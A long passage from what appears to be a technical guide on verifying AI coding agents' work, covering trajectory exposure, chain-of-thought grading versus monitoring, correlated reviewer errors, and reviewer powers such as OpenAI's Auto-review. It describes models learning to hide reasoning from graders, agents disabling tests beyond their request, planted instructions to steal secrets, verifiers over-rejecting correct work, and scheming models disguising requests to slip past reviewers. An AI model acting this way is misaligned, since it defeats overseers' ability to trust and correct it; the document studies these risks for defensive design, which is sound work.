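Recall also doesn't account for false alarms. The researchers did not measure precision, since a comment that matches nothing on their list might still be correct. Reviewers with the map made 1,994 comments in total and diff-only reviewers made 1,945, so the map's higher recall did not come from commenting much more. This is reassuring but indirect evidence, because it is unknown how many of the unmatched comments were wrong.

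### What could reconcile the two studies

The two studies measured different outcomes, which could explain why they seem to disagree about the value of a trajectory. Luo and colleagues counted problems found, while Zhang and colleagues counted tasks solved after the builder had responded. Solving a task also depends on whether the builder understands a finding, has time to act on it and breaks nothing else. A reviewer could therefore find more problems without changing the number of solved tasks, especially if most of the extra problems don't affect the official tests.

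The two studies also differed in what the checking model had before the trajectory was added. Zhang and colleagues' critics always had the task, so the trajectory added only the builder's account. In the other study, the trajectory added both the task and the account. If the task explains much of the gain in that study, Zhang and colleagues' mixed results are roughly what one would expect.

Whether the trajectory helps may also depend on the kind of work. Many Terminal-Bench tasks involve setting up servers or changing a machine, and a list of changed files reveals little about which commands the builder ran, while the trajectory shows them. On SWE-bench, the change to the code is nearly all of the work, and on VisualBench the critic can look at the finished game. In those cases the trajectory adds less evidence but can persuade the verifier just as much. This explanation fits the direction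 of all three results, but nobody has tested it.

Finally, the verifiers differed in strength, and a weaker critic may be easier to mislead than GPT-5.6 Sol. Consistent with this, Guo and colleagues found that their verifiers, which were mostly smaller models, still missed omissions when given raw trajectories.

### Judging the code first

A verifier can get leads from the builder's reasoning without starting from it if it inspects the code first. In what Luo and colleagues call "code-first adversarial scrutiny", the reviewer inspects the diff and repository, forms an assessment, and only then opens the builder's trajectory to challenge that assessment. It checks the builder's assumptions, safety claims and test results, and may report only concrete faults in the code, not complaints about the plan.

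The evidence for this order is modest. Code-first reviewers found 27.08% of the listed problems, slightly more than reviewers given the full trajectory and no set order. On the 51 comments that explained real failures, code-first review ranked second, behind the map. But two of the methods that beat it on overall recall had reviewers go through the trajectory before the code. If seeing the builder's reasoning first badly distorted a reviewer's judgement, those methods should have done worse.

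The experiment did not isolate the effect of order, because the methods also organised the record differently. There is also some evidence that reviews with different starting points find different problems. Over the six combinations, diff-only reviews matched listed problems 428 times, and reviews with the map missed 140 of those. The map reviews made 286 matches that the diff-only reviews missed. Two reviews by the same model always differ somewhat, so the builder's account may not have caused those 140 misses, but they are a reason to use both kinds of review.

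The harness can enforce the order instead of asking the verifier to follow it:

1. The verifier first receives the request, the acceptance criteria, the recorded changes, the repository and a sandbox. The trajectory is not yet anywhere it can read.
2. It runs its probes and submits its findings, which the harness saves.
3. The harness then supplies the builder's messages or a short list of claims, each linked to the event that supports it. The verifier looks for assumptions that nobody tested, failures that the builder may have repaired too narrowly, and claims that go further than the recorded checks.
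4. The verifier turns each of these into a new probe. It may withdraw an earlier finding only by citing an acceptance criterion or a new result.

The last rule deals with the main danger of the second stage. Suppose the verifier finds that the hotel refuses a refund on Wednesday morning, then reads that the builder counts from the arrival date "as requested". The owner's condition contains no such request, so the finding stays. The harness saved the first set of findings, so the owner can also see which ones the verifier dropped after reading the explanation. This stricter version is a reasonable design, but no experiment here has tested it.

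It also costs more than a single pass. For a small change with a clear diff, the request and the diff are probably enough. The second stage makes more sense when much of the work happened outside the diff, when the builder struggled, or when a missed defect would have serious consequences.

### When the verdict trains the builder

Another reason to withhold the reasoning applies when the verdict is used as a reward in training. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many attempts, a grader scores them, and training makes the model more likely to behave as it did in the high-scoring ones. An attempt may include the model's chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem before acting. If the grader can read that text, its scores reward reasoning that looks good as well as good work.

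Suppose the builder thinks, "The tests only use March dates, so I can leave October broken." A grader that reads this will probably give a low score. The model might then learn to fix October, or it might learn to leave October broken and stop writing down why. The second outcome is worse than learning nothing, because people lose a way of finding out what the model is doing.

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* defines monitorability, the property at risk, as a monitor's ability to predict important facts about an agent's behaviour, such as whether it is deceiving someone. OpenAI found that reinforcement learning at the largest scales in current use did not appear to reduce monitorability much. This finding concerns such training in general, so it offers limited reassurance about graders that score the reasoning itself.

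Such grading has already happened by accident, a warning that a grader can easily receive more information than its designers intended. *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, describes how graders scored the chain of thought in some of the training for recent OpenAI models. OpenAI investigated whether this had damaged monitorability and presented evidence that it had not. The Redwood reviewer mostly agreed with the analysis.

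The remedy is to give grading and monitoring to different models. The grader sees the request, the finished work and the test results, and sets the reward. The monitor reads the reasoning and reports to people, without affecting the reward. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* likewise lists agentic code review and chain-of-thought monitoring as separate layers of defence. The separation has to continue after the monitor raises an alarm, because developers who keep retraining a model until the alarms stop are using the monitor as a grader, only more slowly.

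This argument doesn't apply to an ordinary review of the hotel's cancellation page, where the verdict decides only whether the owner accepts the work. It would apply if someone later trained a model on the saved sessions that the verifier had accepted. A harness that might supply training data should therefore save the code-first verdict separately, so that later training can use a score that the builder's reasoning did not influence.

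### When separation fails without anyone noticing

A developer may intend to withhold the builder's reasoning from the verifier and fail to do so. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (Soldani, 2026) describes one way this happens in Claude Code, Anthropic's harness for coding agents. A Claude Code session can start subagents, which are further instances of the model that do part of the work. An ordinary subagent starts without the parent's conversation, but a "fork" inherits all of it, along with the parent's instructions, tools and model.

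According to Soldani, who checked the handbook against Anthropic's documentation, Claude can start forks on its own by default. If the hotel owner types "have someone check this independently", Claude may hand the job to a copy of the conversation that produced the mistake. The copy can then report that it has reviewed the refund rule and agrees with it, without anything in the report looking unusual.

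Soldani suggests defining a reviewer subagent in advance and calling it by name with an @-mention, which guarantees that it runs. Describing the reviewer in a sentence instead leaves Claude to decide whether to use it. The owner can also forbid forks in the permission settings. The terminology is confusing because a skill (a saved procedure) with the setting `context: fork` runs in a subagent and is not a fork of the conversation.

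Even an ordinary subagent may receive parts of the builder's account. Soldani notes that it reads the same project instructions by default, and it also receives a message delegating the job. If the builder writes that message, it can pass on its whole diagnosis in one line: "Please confirm that refunds now work, counting 48 hours from the arrival date." The harness should instead write the message from the owner's request. Code comments and commit messages can contain the same explanation, as in the Selenium review, where every model relied on a comment that the code contradicted. The verifier has to see them because they are part of the work, but its instructions should identify them as claims.

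The builder's reasoning can also reach the verifier through a shared workspace. Zhang and colleagues' critics worked in the builder's live sandbox, which could still have contained notes and test scripts from the build. A clean copy of the recorded repository excludes any of these files that the builder left outside the repository.

Findings can also change when the builder relays them. In Song's experiment on fresh sessions, the session that launched the reviews also copied their results into files. For one run, 92% of the descriptions appeared word for word in the script that wrote those files, so Song could not confirm that they were the reviewer's unedited output and excluded the run. A harness can prevent this uncertainty by saving the verifier's report directly, before the builder can summarise it.

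The surest check is to save the exact input that the verifier received and read it. A quicker test is to put a harmless code word in the builder's conversation, keep it out of every file, and ask the supposedly fresh verifier for it. A correct answer shows that the verifier inherited the conversation, but failure to answer doesn't rule out that the delegation message contained the diagnosis. Checking for that requires reading the saved input.

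## Choosing the model that does the checking

A verifier can have a fresh context, the whole repository and its own sandbox and still repeat the builder's mistake. Suppose the hotel's verifier never sees the builder's explanation of the refund deadline. It still counts 48 hours back from midnight on each booking's arrival date, perhaps because much of the code it learned from handles dates that way. Its probe then agrees with the faulty program. More access would not help, because the verifier already has the noon check-in time and does not use it.

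The usual remedy is to choose a different model, preferably from another company. How much this helps depends on how often the two models miss the same faults.

### The arithmetic of shared misses

Suppose two verifiers check the same work, each misses a share m of the faults, and a fault gets through only if both miss it. The share that gets through is

m² + r·m(1 − m)

where r is the correlation between their misses. To see where this comes from, score each fault 1 if a verifier misses it and 0 if not. If the verifiers err independently, both scores are 1 with probability m². The variance of each score is m(1 − m), and multiplying it by r gives the extra joint misses that the correlation causes. With m = 0.2:

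| Correlation r | Faults that both verifiers miss |
|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 4% |
| 0.25 | 8% |
| 0.5 | 12% |
| 1 (identical misses) | 20% |

At r = 0.5, the second verifier cuts missed faults from 20% to 12%, half the reduction an independent one would achieve.

If two verifiers miss shares a and b of the faults, and their misses have correlation r, the share that both miss is ab + r√(a(1 − a)·b(1 − b)). When the first verifier misses 20% of faults, adding one that misses 40% independently of the first leaves 8% undetected, compared with 12% for one that also misses 20% but has a correlation of 0.5 with the first. A weaker model can therefore be the better addition.

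A second verifier also adds false rejections. If either verifier can block a change, and each wrongly rejects 10% of sound changes independently of the other, together they reject 19% of sound changes.

Correlated errors matter with a single verifier too. The faults that reach it are the ones the builder failed to notice. A verifier that misses 20% of faults in general may miss far more of these if it tends to overlook the same kinds of faults as the builder.

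### Programs that fail together

In N-version programming, separate teams write several programs from one specification, the programs run side by side, and the system uses the majority's answer. Engineers once hoped this would make software reliable because the programs would fail independently. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

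In one experiment, 27 students at two universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million more tests and compared the outputs with those of a thoroughly tested reference program. Six programs never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, while the researchers' test statistic implies only about 126 such tests if the failures had been independent.

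About half of the faults occurred in more than one program. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one student checked for only one of these angles. The shared faults involved programs from both universities, so local teaching cannot explain them. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder and lead different people to the same mistake.

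Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to this one problem and did not claim that N-version programming never works. Its supporters still objected. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of them of misrepresenting the work.

Programs written by different coding agents also tend to fail on the same inputs. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the same specification to 23 models in five harnesses and three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 tests. On a million further tests, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with 115 expected if their failures were independent. Many programs had the same geometric fault. To decide whether three points fit inside a circle, they calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which is not always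 the smallest circle that contains them. Of 158 pairs of faulty programs from different harnesses, 87 failed on exactly the same inputs.

Taking the majority answer of three programs still reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131 per million. However, that average includes many groups with at least two flawless programs, and the worst groups failed on 419 inputs even with voting.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) gives a broader estimate, based on 224 programming problems and twelve mostly older or smaller models. Voting among five programs achieved 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, and only 24% when all five came from one model. Failures overlapped most on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input. Asking the model to reason step by step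 or to be creative barely reduced the overlap.

These experiments show that models write the same faults, but they don't show whether models also overlook the same faults in review. That is plausible, because a model that would have used the wrong circle itself may be less likely to flag it in someone else's code.

### Agreement on wrong answers

Studies of question answering come closer to the verifier's task. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. On a second set, with 349 models and usually more options per question, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

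Models from the same company were more likely to agree on wrong answers. So were more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Two of the best models from different companies may therefore be less independent than they seem.

Kim and colleagues also used several models as judges, with each judge marking another model's answer right if it matched the judge's own. The judges overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves because they accepted any wrong answer they had also given.

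Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested judges that read written answers and decided, without an answer key, whether each was correct. They needed a measure of similarity that accuracy alone does not inflate, since two models that are each right 90% of the time agree on at least 81% of questions by chance. Their measure is

(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

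A score of 0 means two models agree no more than independent models of the same accuracy would. The score also reflects which wrong answer each model chose and how confident it was.

In a study of nine judge models and 39 models being judged, judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. One Qwen judge marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% to 41%). The researchers also compared 130 models with others of similar accuracy from different developers, and found that the errors of more capable models were more alike.

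Both studies used older models and questions with a fixed set of answers. A verifier that runs code gets evidence that can correct its first guess, so these results probably overstate the overlap between well-equipped verifiers.

### Do models favour their own work?

Self-preference is a separate risk, where a judge marks its own model's work higher than it deserves. Studies from 2026 differ on how common this is. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) reports that eight of 20 models favoured their own answers, nine marked them down and three had no clear bias. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the strongest bias against its own answers.

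Some of the disagreement about self-preference comes from how it is measured. A judge may choose its own answer because that answer is better, or because the judge is guessing on a hard question. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) reproduced four well-known experiments and attributed an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference to the judges' uncertainty.

Some bias seems to remain. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), judges marked work against written criteria, much as a verifier does. On programming problems, self-preference was strongest for answers that a judge recognised as its own. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) compared judges with human labels and with six control judges, and found that most judges favoured answers from their own model or a related one. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) found no detectable preference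 for a model's own text in its data, but in one experiment it describes, just labelling an answer as the judge's own changed the score.

Self-preference is therefore a weak reason to rule out a model without testing it. The harness can easily reduce the risk by leaving the builder's name out of the verifier's input.

### OpenAI's reviewer on Codex's code

OpenAI's code reviewer and code generator share one underlying model, so the reviewer's results might indicate whether sharing a model matters. Trębacz and colleagues report that the reviewer commented on 36% of the changes that Codex wrote entirely by itself in the cloud. Of those comments, 46% led the author to edit the code, compared with 53% of comments on human-written changes. They concluded that the reviewer was similarly effective on both kinds of changes.

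The comparison cannot settle whether the reviewer shares Codex's blind spots, because it counts only the comments the reviewer made, and a shared blind spot produces no comment. Suppose human-written and Codex-written changes each contain 100 faults, and the reviewer reports 60 in the human code and 30 in Codex's. If authors act on half the comments in each case, the edit rates are identical, even though the reviewer missed 40 faults in the human code and 70 in Codex's.

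The seven-point gap doesn't prove that a blind spot exists either. People may give Codex different kinds of tasks, and if its changes contain fewer faults, a larger share of the comments on them will be false alarms. Edits are also an imperfect measure of whether a comment was right, since authors may accept a harmless suggestion or ignore a real fault. They also often used Codex to make the edits.

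In another OpenAI test on known bugs, the reviewer consistently found a larger share of the bugs in human-written code than in Codex's. Its performance on Codex's code also dropped faster as the researchers reduced the computing it could use. These results hint that the reviewer is weaker at checking code written by its own model. But the test used only bugs that an earlier OpenAI review model had flagged and people had confirmed, so it could not include faults that the whole line of models misses.

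Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that they have no clean, direct measurement. A better experiment would give OpenAI's reviewer and an equally capable one from another company the same code changes with known faults, some written by Codex and some by other builders. If OpenAI's reviewer did worse only on the Codex changes, the shared model would be a likely cause.

### A different model or a better one

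In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 review their own and each other's solutions to 116 programming-contest problems. The reviewer could not run code. It returned either the original program or a corrected version, and the returned program was checked against hidden tests.

| Builder | Solved without review | Solved after review by Claude Opus 4.7 | Solved after review by GPT-5.5 |
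|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

The reviewer's skill on these problems seems to have mattered more than whether it was a different model from the one that wrote the program. Claude repaired 26 of GPT-5.5's programs and broke five, while GPT-5.5 repaired three of Claude's and broke 13. Both pairs should have gained if a different perspective mattered most. GPT-5.5 also improved its own programs considerably.

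The stronger pair, in which GPT-5.5 wrote and Claude reviewed, cost $0.44 per problem. Claude alone cost $0.23 and solved slightly more problems.

Song offers some evidence that different models notice different faults. The planted-error experiment on Claude's work also used models from other companies as reviewers. One review by a fresh Claude session and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7% of the errors, while two reviews by fresh Claude sessions found 42.7%. The two Claude sessions also overlapped more, with both finding 52.2% of the errors that either found, compared with 37% to 46% for pairs of different models.

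But two GPT-5.4 reviews did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair, so GPT-5.4 may simply have been a better reviewer. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model, scored no higher than Claude did when reviewing its own work, despite coming from another company.

Changing models may also change how strict the verifier is without making it more accurate. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) had ten current models review pairs of implementations of the same request, one wrong and one correct. The four Claude models, two GLM models and Kimi K3 accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong implementations. GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 and GPT-5.6 were stricter but rejected 41% to 58% of the correct ones. The models accepted the correct version and rejected the wrong one in only 4% to 19% of pairs. An owner who replaced a lenient verifier with a strict one would see many more rejections and might wrongly conclude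 that the new verifier was catching more faults.

### Can a cheaper model check a stronger one?

A weaker model can check a stronger one when finding a fault is much easier than doing the work. Trębacz and colleagues note that writing a correct change can require a broad search, while showing that a change is wrong may take only one well-chosen case. Their reviewer found a large share of known serious bugs with a small fraction of the computing that the generator used. But the reviewer was the same model as the generator, working for less time, so the result doesn't show that a weaker model could do as well.

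Zhang and colleagues' comparison provides more direct evidence. Its cheap critic, which could run its own checks, improved the work of seven builders. Guo and colleagues' smallest model also judged patches well once it had the official test results. Both verifiers had more to rely on than their own reasoning.

GPT-5.5 had no such help when it reviewed Claude's programs. It had to solve a hard problem by reasoning alone, and it could replace Claude's answer with its own. Kim and colleagues' judges similarly underestimated models more accurate than themselves, because a judge that gets a question wrong will mark the right answer wrong. When a weak verifier has to work out the whole answer, it will probably reject more correct answers as the builder improves.

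To check the hotel's booking code, a small model can book a Friday stay, cancel at nine on Wednesday morning and see whether the full refund arrives. It would be a poor choice for judging from the code alone whether two guests who click at the same moment could both book the same room. That requires careful reasoning about the order of events, and a wrong step might look convincing. A small model could still run many simultaneous bookings in a sandbox, but finding no double bookings would not rule out a rare one.

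A weaker model may also have learned something that a stronger one hasn't. Goel and colleagues trained larger models on labels from smaller models that had specialised in a task, and the larger models improved more when the two had made different mistakes before this training. The study concerned training rather than review, but its result is a reason to test a weaker model from another family before ruling it out.

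### Making copies of one model disagree

An owner who has only one suitable model can try to make its copies challenge each other. Qiu and Gill (2026), in *Adversarial Review*, used Claude Sonnet 4.5 for every role. One copy, the builder, writes the code, and a second, the reviewer, criticises it. A third, the critic, challenges the review, and the reviewer and critic exchange up to five rounds of text while the code stays unchanged. The builder then edits the code, and the process repeats until the critic immediately agrees with a review that reports no faults.

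The researchers compared six methods on 105 programming-contest problems:

| Method | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| One attempt, no review | 77% |
| The builder criticises its own code | 77% |
| One separate reviewer | 77% |
| Two reviewers working independently | 75% |
| MARS: three reviewers and a fourth copy that combines their reviews | 82% |
| Adversarial Review | 87% |

(The paper's text also gives 85% for MARS, but the five-point lead that it claims over MARS fits 82%.)

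Adding a second independent copy of the reviewer did not help here, which is what we would expect if both copies tended to miss the same errors. Adversarial Review's success is harder to interpret because its builder could revise repeatedly, while the builders with one or two reviewers revised only once. Qiu and Gill did not test a single reviewer with the same number of revisions, so the extra revisions may account for some of the gain.

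In a review of 100 real pull requests, the method initially had the lowest F1 score, 0.457, while the three other review methods scored 0.495 to 0.503. In one case, the critic pointed out a real fault, the reviewer confidently dismissed it without citing any code, and the critic gave in. Qiu and Gill call this "false consensus". Song's pilot had a similar problem.

The researchers changed only the instructions. The critic now had to agree, disagree by citing code that contradicted the review, or raise a concern that it could not yet support. The reviewer had to answer such a concern by citing code that confirmed or refuted its own finding. The score rose to 0.533, the best of the five. But the researchers wrote these rules after studying failures on the same benchmark, so the improvement may be smaller on new pull requests.

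Adversarial Review solved 75.2% of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, compared with 72.6% for MARS and 71.6% for the builder alone. It used about 4.5 times as many tokens as the builder alone. In one task, the critic caught a mistake in the first review, and the builder then fixed the cause of a fault, while the two other methods patched only its effects. In another, the reviewer asked about a use of the program that was not in the request. The critic did not object, and the builder added unnecessary code that made the patch fail. A critic should therefore also check each finding against the acceptance criteria.

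### Measuring the overlap yourself

None of these results gives the correlation for a particular pair of models on a particular project, but the owner, or whoever runs the harness, can estimate it by planting known faults.

1. Take about 100 changes that are known to be sound and put one fault in each. Undoing old bug fixes is a good source because those mistakes really happened. People should write most of the others, since a model may plant only faults that it would notice. Include omissions and edge cases.
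2. Add some untouched changes to count false rejections.
3. Have each verifier review every change separately, with a fresh context and the same evidence and tools. Run one verifier twice to see how much its own results vary.
4. Count a catch only if the verifier identifies the planted fault. A rejection for some other reason does not count.
5. For every fault, record which verifiers missed it, then count the faults that both missed.

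Suppose the candidates are model A and a weaker model B, and the results for 100 faults are:

| Pair | Missed by the first | Missed by the second | Missed by both | Expected if independent | Correlation r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and a second run of A | 20 | 20 | 16 | 4 | 0.75 |
| A and B | 20 | 30 | 9 | 6 | 0.16 |

The correlation r equals the observed share of joint misses minus the expected share, divided by √(a(1 − a)·b(1 − b)). For A and B, that is (0.09 − 0.06) / √(0.16 × 0.21), or about 0.16. B is the weaker verifier, but pairing it with A leaves 9 faults missed, compared with 16 when A runs twice. With only 100 faults, that difference could still be partly luck, so it is worth planting more faults before paying for a second model on every change. The owner should also compare how many of the untouched changes each pair rejects.

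The builder did not make the planted faults, so a verifier might catch most of them and still overlook the mistakes that this builder tends to make. The owner can test for this by saving the builder's real failures, such as work that hidden tests or guests' complaints later exposed, and giving them to both verifiers. Suppose A misses 20% of the planted faults but half of the real ones. The real ones may just be harder. But if B misses about 30% of both, A probably shares some of the builder's blind spots, and B may be the better verifier for that builder even though it did worse on the planted faults.

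## Deciding what the verifier may do with its findings

If the hotel's verifier finds that a guest who cancels a Friday stay at nine on Wednesday morning gets no refund, what happens next depends on the powers the harness gives it. There are five powers, and a verifier can have several at once.

| Power | What happens to the refund fault | What the owner gains | What she risks |
|---|---|---|---|
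| Comment | The builder reads about it and may ignore it | A wrong finding does little harm | A right finding may have no effect |
| Demand an answer | The builder must fix it or explain why not | The builder cannot silently skip the finding | The builder may claim a fix that doesn't work |
| Block acceptance | The page stays offline until the verifier accepts it | The fault cannot reach guests | Sound work gets stuck as well |
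| Repair the work | The verifier changes the refund code itself | The fix arrives without another exchange | The verifier then judges its own code |
| Refer it to a person | The owner decides | Her own intention settles the question | She may be too busy to look properly |

### When a finding is worth reporting

Even a comment costs something, because someone has to work out whether it is right. Trębacz and colleagues at OpenAI weigh the costs of a finding against its benefit like this:

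P(correct) × cost saved − cost of human checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

P(correct) is the probability that the finding is right. To take some invented values, suppose that catching a real fault now saves 60 minutes of later work, that checking any finding takes 10 minutes, and that a false alarm wastes another 15, perhaps on a needless edit. Writing P for P(correct), the expected value in minutes is

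60P − 10 − 15(1 − P) = 75P − 25

This is zero when P = 1/3. A finding with a 50% chance of being right saves 12.5 minutes on average, while one with a 20% chance loses 10 minutes.

The break-even value of P is lower for faults that would waste more time later. If a fault would waste ten hours, it is worth reporting at any P above about 4%. Correcting a misspelt code comment might save five minutes, which is less than the time needed to check the finding, so the misspelling isn't worth reporting even if the verifier is certain of it.

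According to *Refute-or-Promote* (2026), the data-transfer program curl permanently closed its reward scheme for security reports after AI-generated submissions drove the confirmed share, and so P, below 5%. With the values above, checking a report when P is 5% loses about 21 minutes on average. A real security hole can do far more harm than the loss of an hour, so curl's break-even point was presumably lower, but its maintainers still had to check every report.

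To use the formula, the owner needs an estimate of P. OpenAI's *Build Code Review with the Codex SDK* includes a sample prompt that requests an overall verdict with a confidence score between 0 and 1. That score covers the whole change rather than each finding, and a model's stated confidence may not match how often it is right. The owner can request a score for each finding and record which findings prove correct. If only four in ten of the findings scored 0.8 prove correct, she should use 0.4 as P for findings with that score.

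Trębacz and colleagues gave up some recall to get fewer false alarms, because people bypass a reviewer that is slow or noisy. Developers can shift the balance with written instructions that tell the reviewer to report only the most certain and critical faults, as many faults as possible, or something in between.

### Why a training reward can be more sensitive

False alarms matter much less when a verifier scores a model's attempts during training than when it reviews code in deployment. Trębacz and colleagues explain that the aim in training is to catch as many mistakes as possible, and that the check can use extra information about the task, so it doesn't have to guess what a developer wanted. A deployed reviewer gets ambiguous code, often with an incomplete specification, and people will stop trusting it if it keeps insisting on a wrong guess about what they intended.

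In training, nobody spends ten minutes checking each finding, and a false alarm lowers only one score among a great many. If checking takes no time and a false alarm does as much harm as losing one minute, the formula roughly implies that a finding that could save 60 minutes is worth acting on at any P above about 2%. When people have to read the finding, the threshold is a third.

This tolerance has a limit, because the builder learns from false alarms that recur. If a check wrongly penalises code for lacking error messages, the builder may learn to add them everywhere. Trębacz and colleagues warn that a model trained too hard to satisfy such a check could become overly cautious or stylised in ways that frustrate users. OpenAI therefore treats training its human-facing reviewer as a separate task.

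### What becomes of comments

OpenAI's reviewer comments on code changes, and the author of each change decides what to do about the comments. It reviews every pull request inside the company, where authors change the code in response to 52.7% of its comments, often with help from Codex. By October 2025, it was also reviewing more than 100,000 external pull requests a day, and over 80% of the reactions to its comments were positive.

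These are good results for a tool that people are free to ignore, but they cover only the comments it made. Trębacz and colleagues call over-reliance "a serious risk" because teams could start to treat a review with no comments as a guarantee of safety rather than one layer of defence. They also report that fewer merged changes needed bug fixes later, but give no number.

Other AI reviewers do worse. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) covers 278,790 review conversations in 300 open-source projects. When a person reviewed human-written code, 47.6% of conversations led to a related change without any exchange with an AI agent, but when an AI agent reviewed human-written code, its first comment led directly to a related change in only 24.5% of cases. Of the conversations that AI agents started, 85% to 87% ended after the first comment.

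It is hard to know how much was lost. Some of the ignored comments were surely wrong or trivial, and giving a verifier only the power to comment is meant to let people ignore those. But a correct finding about the hotel's refunds could also be ignored without anyone deciding it was wrong.

### Making the builder answer

The harness can prevent that by keeping the task open until the builder has answered every finding. GitHub, where many projects keep their code, already has a mild version of this for people, letting them record why they are resolving a comment from Copilot, its AI reviewer (GitHub, 2026).

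An answer can still be wrong. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (Alenezi, 2026) follows one comment through several versions of a program. The reviewer comments that a function accepts −3 when it should reject any quantity that isn't positive.

1. Someone reformats the code. The comment now counts as outdated because its line has changed, but the function still accepts −3.
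2. The author adds a guard that rejects negative numbers. The reviewer's example now passes, but the function still accepts zero.
3. The author moves the check into a helper function with the correct limit, which fixes the fault.
4. A later edit to the helper lets zero through again.

Alenezi tested ways of tracking such concerns, using 441 examples in artificial histories of small Python programs. A rule that treated a changed line as a repair marked the concern as resolved in 72.9% of the cases where the fault was still there. A method that ran checks for each concern, and reran them whenever code they depended on changed, made that mistake in 11% of cases. Because the histories were artificial, these percentages don't measure how often real projects lose track of a fault.

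They do suggest that when the builder reports a fix, it should identify the version that contains the repair and give a command that anyone can run to confirm it. If the builder disagrees with a finding, it should cite an acceptance criterion or a test result.

### Blocking acceptance

Blocking gives the verifier authority over the builder, but it also makes false alarms waste more time. If blocking a sound change wastes 120 minutes instead of 15, and the other invented values stay the same, the break-even probability rises from 33% to 72%. It would then make sense for the verifier to comment on a fault with an estimated probability of 50%, but not to block the change.

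Models often reject correct work when asked to check it. *RTLReviewBench* (2026) tested twelve models on code that describes computer chips, using matched pairs of correct and faulty designs. The models rarely missed bugs but routinely rejected correct designs. Making them reason before giving the verdict, rather than after it, removed much of this over-rejection. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) also finds that models frequently judge correct code as failing its requirements, and that more detailed prompts can make this worse. A harness that lets a verifier block work should therefore ask for evidence before the verdict.

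GitHub has been cautious about giving its AI reviewer, Copilot, a formal say. By default, Copilot leaves a comment that doesn't count towards the approvals a change needs. Since September, project owners have been able to make its approval count (GitHub, *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*, 2026), though the approval lapses if the author then adds new code. This setting lets Copilot approve changes but not block them, so the main danger is that its approval of a faulty change could replace one that a person would have refused.

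Spotify lets a model veto changes. *Background Coding Agents*, a December 2025 post by its engineers, describes agents that change thousands of software components without direct supervision. The builder can call a tool to verify its work, but it doesn't know which checks the tool runs or how. The harness chooses the checks based on what it finds in the component and returns only the most relevant error messages, so the builder doesn't have to process pages of test output.

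At Spotify, a model acting as judge compares the diff with the original request after the ordinary checks. Spotify added the judge because some agents did more than they were asked to, such as reorganising code or switching off unreliable tests. All the checks run again before the agent can open a pull request. If one fails, the harness doesn't open the pull request and shows the user an error.

Spotify's judge vetoes about a quarter of sessions, and the builder corrects course in half of those. Spotify had not yet evaluated the judge, so nobody knows how many vetoes were right. A correction may also mean only that the builder found a version the judge would accept.

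The veto may still be a sensible choice for Spotify, which is unusual in regarding a session that produces no pull request as a minor annoyance. Its worst outcome is a change that passes the automated tests but doesn't work properly, since people are unlikely to spot one such change among thousands. A wrong veto is more serious for a hotel that needs its cancellation page this week.

### A veto over single actions

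A verifier can also make binding decisions about individual actions. In *Codex*, the builder works inside a sandbox and must ask permission to do anything outside it, such as contacting a new website. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate agent that answers these requests in place of the user. In the paper's illustration, 10,000 actions lead to 720 requests. Auto-review approves 713, or about 99%, and denies seven. The builder finds a safer way to continue after four of the denials and stops to ask the user after the other three.

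According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the harness gives the builder a reason for each denial and tells it not to seek the same result by a workaround. The harness interrupts the run after three denials in a row or ten within the last 50 reviews. A user can overrule a denial, but only for one retry of that exact action, and the reviewer checks the retry too.

The approval rate mostly reflects how harmless the requests were. On artificial test cases, Auto-review denied 90.3% of the actions in which an overeager agent did something risky, such as weakening security settings. It denied 99.3% of those in which an attacker had planted instructions to steal secrets, upload data or run malicious code. The second figure fell to 90.2% when the test also included destructive deletions and data tampering, although Trębacz and colleagues consider most of the missed cases not serious enough to deny.

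They write that Auto-review "should not be treated as a guarantee of security", because testers misled it into approving some commands. They also do not present it as protection against scheming, where a model hides its real aims. Such a model could make its request look harmless, or act inside the sandbox, where Auto-review does not check its actions.

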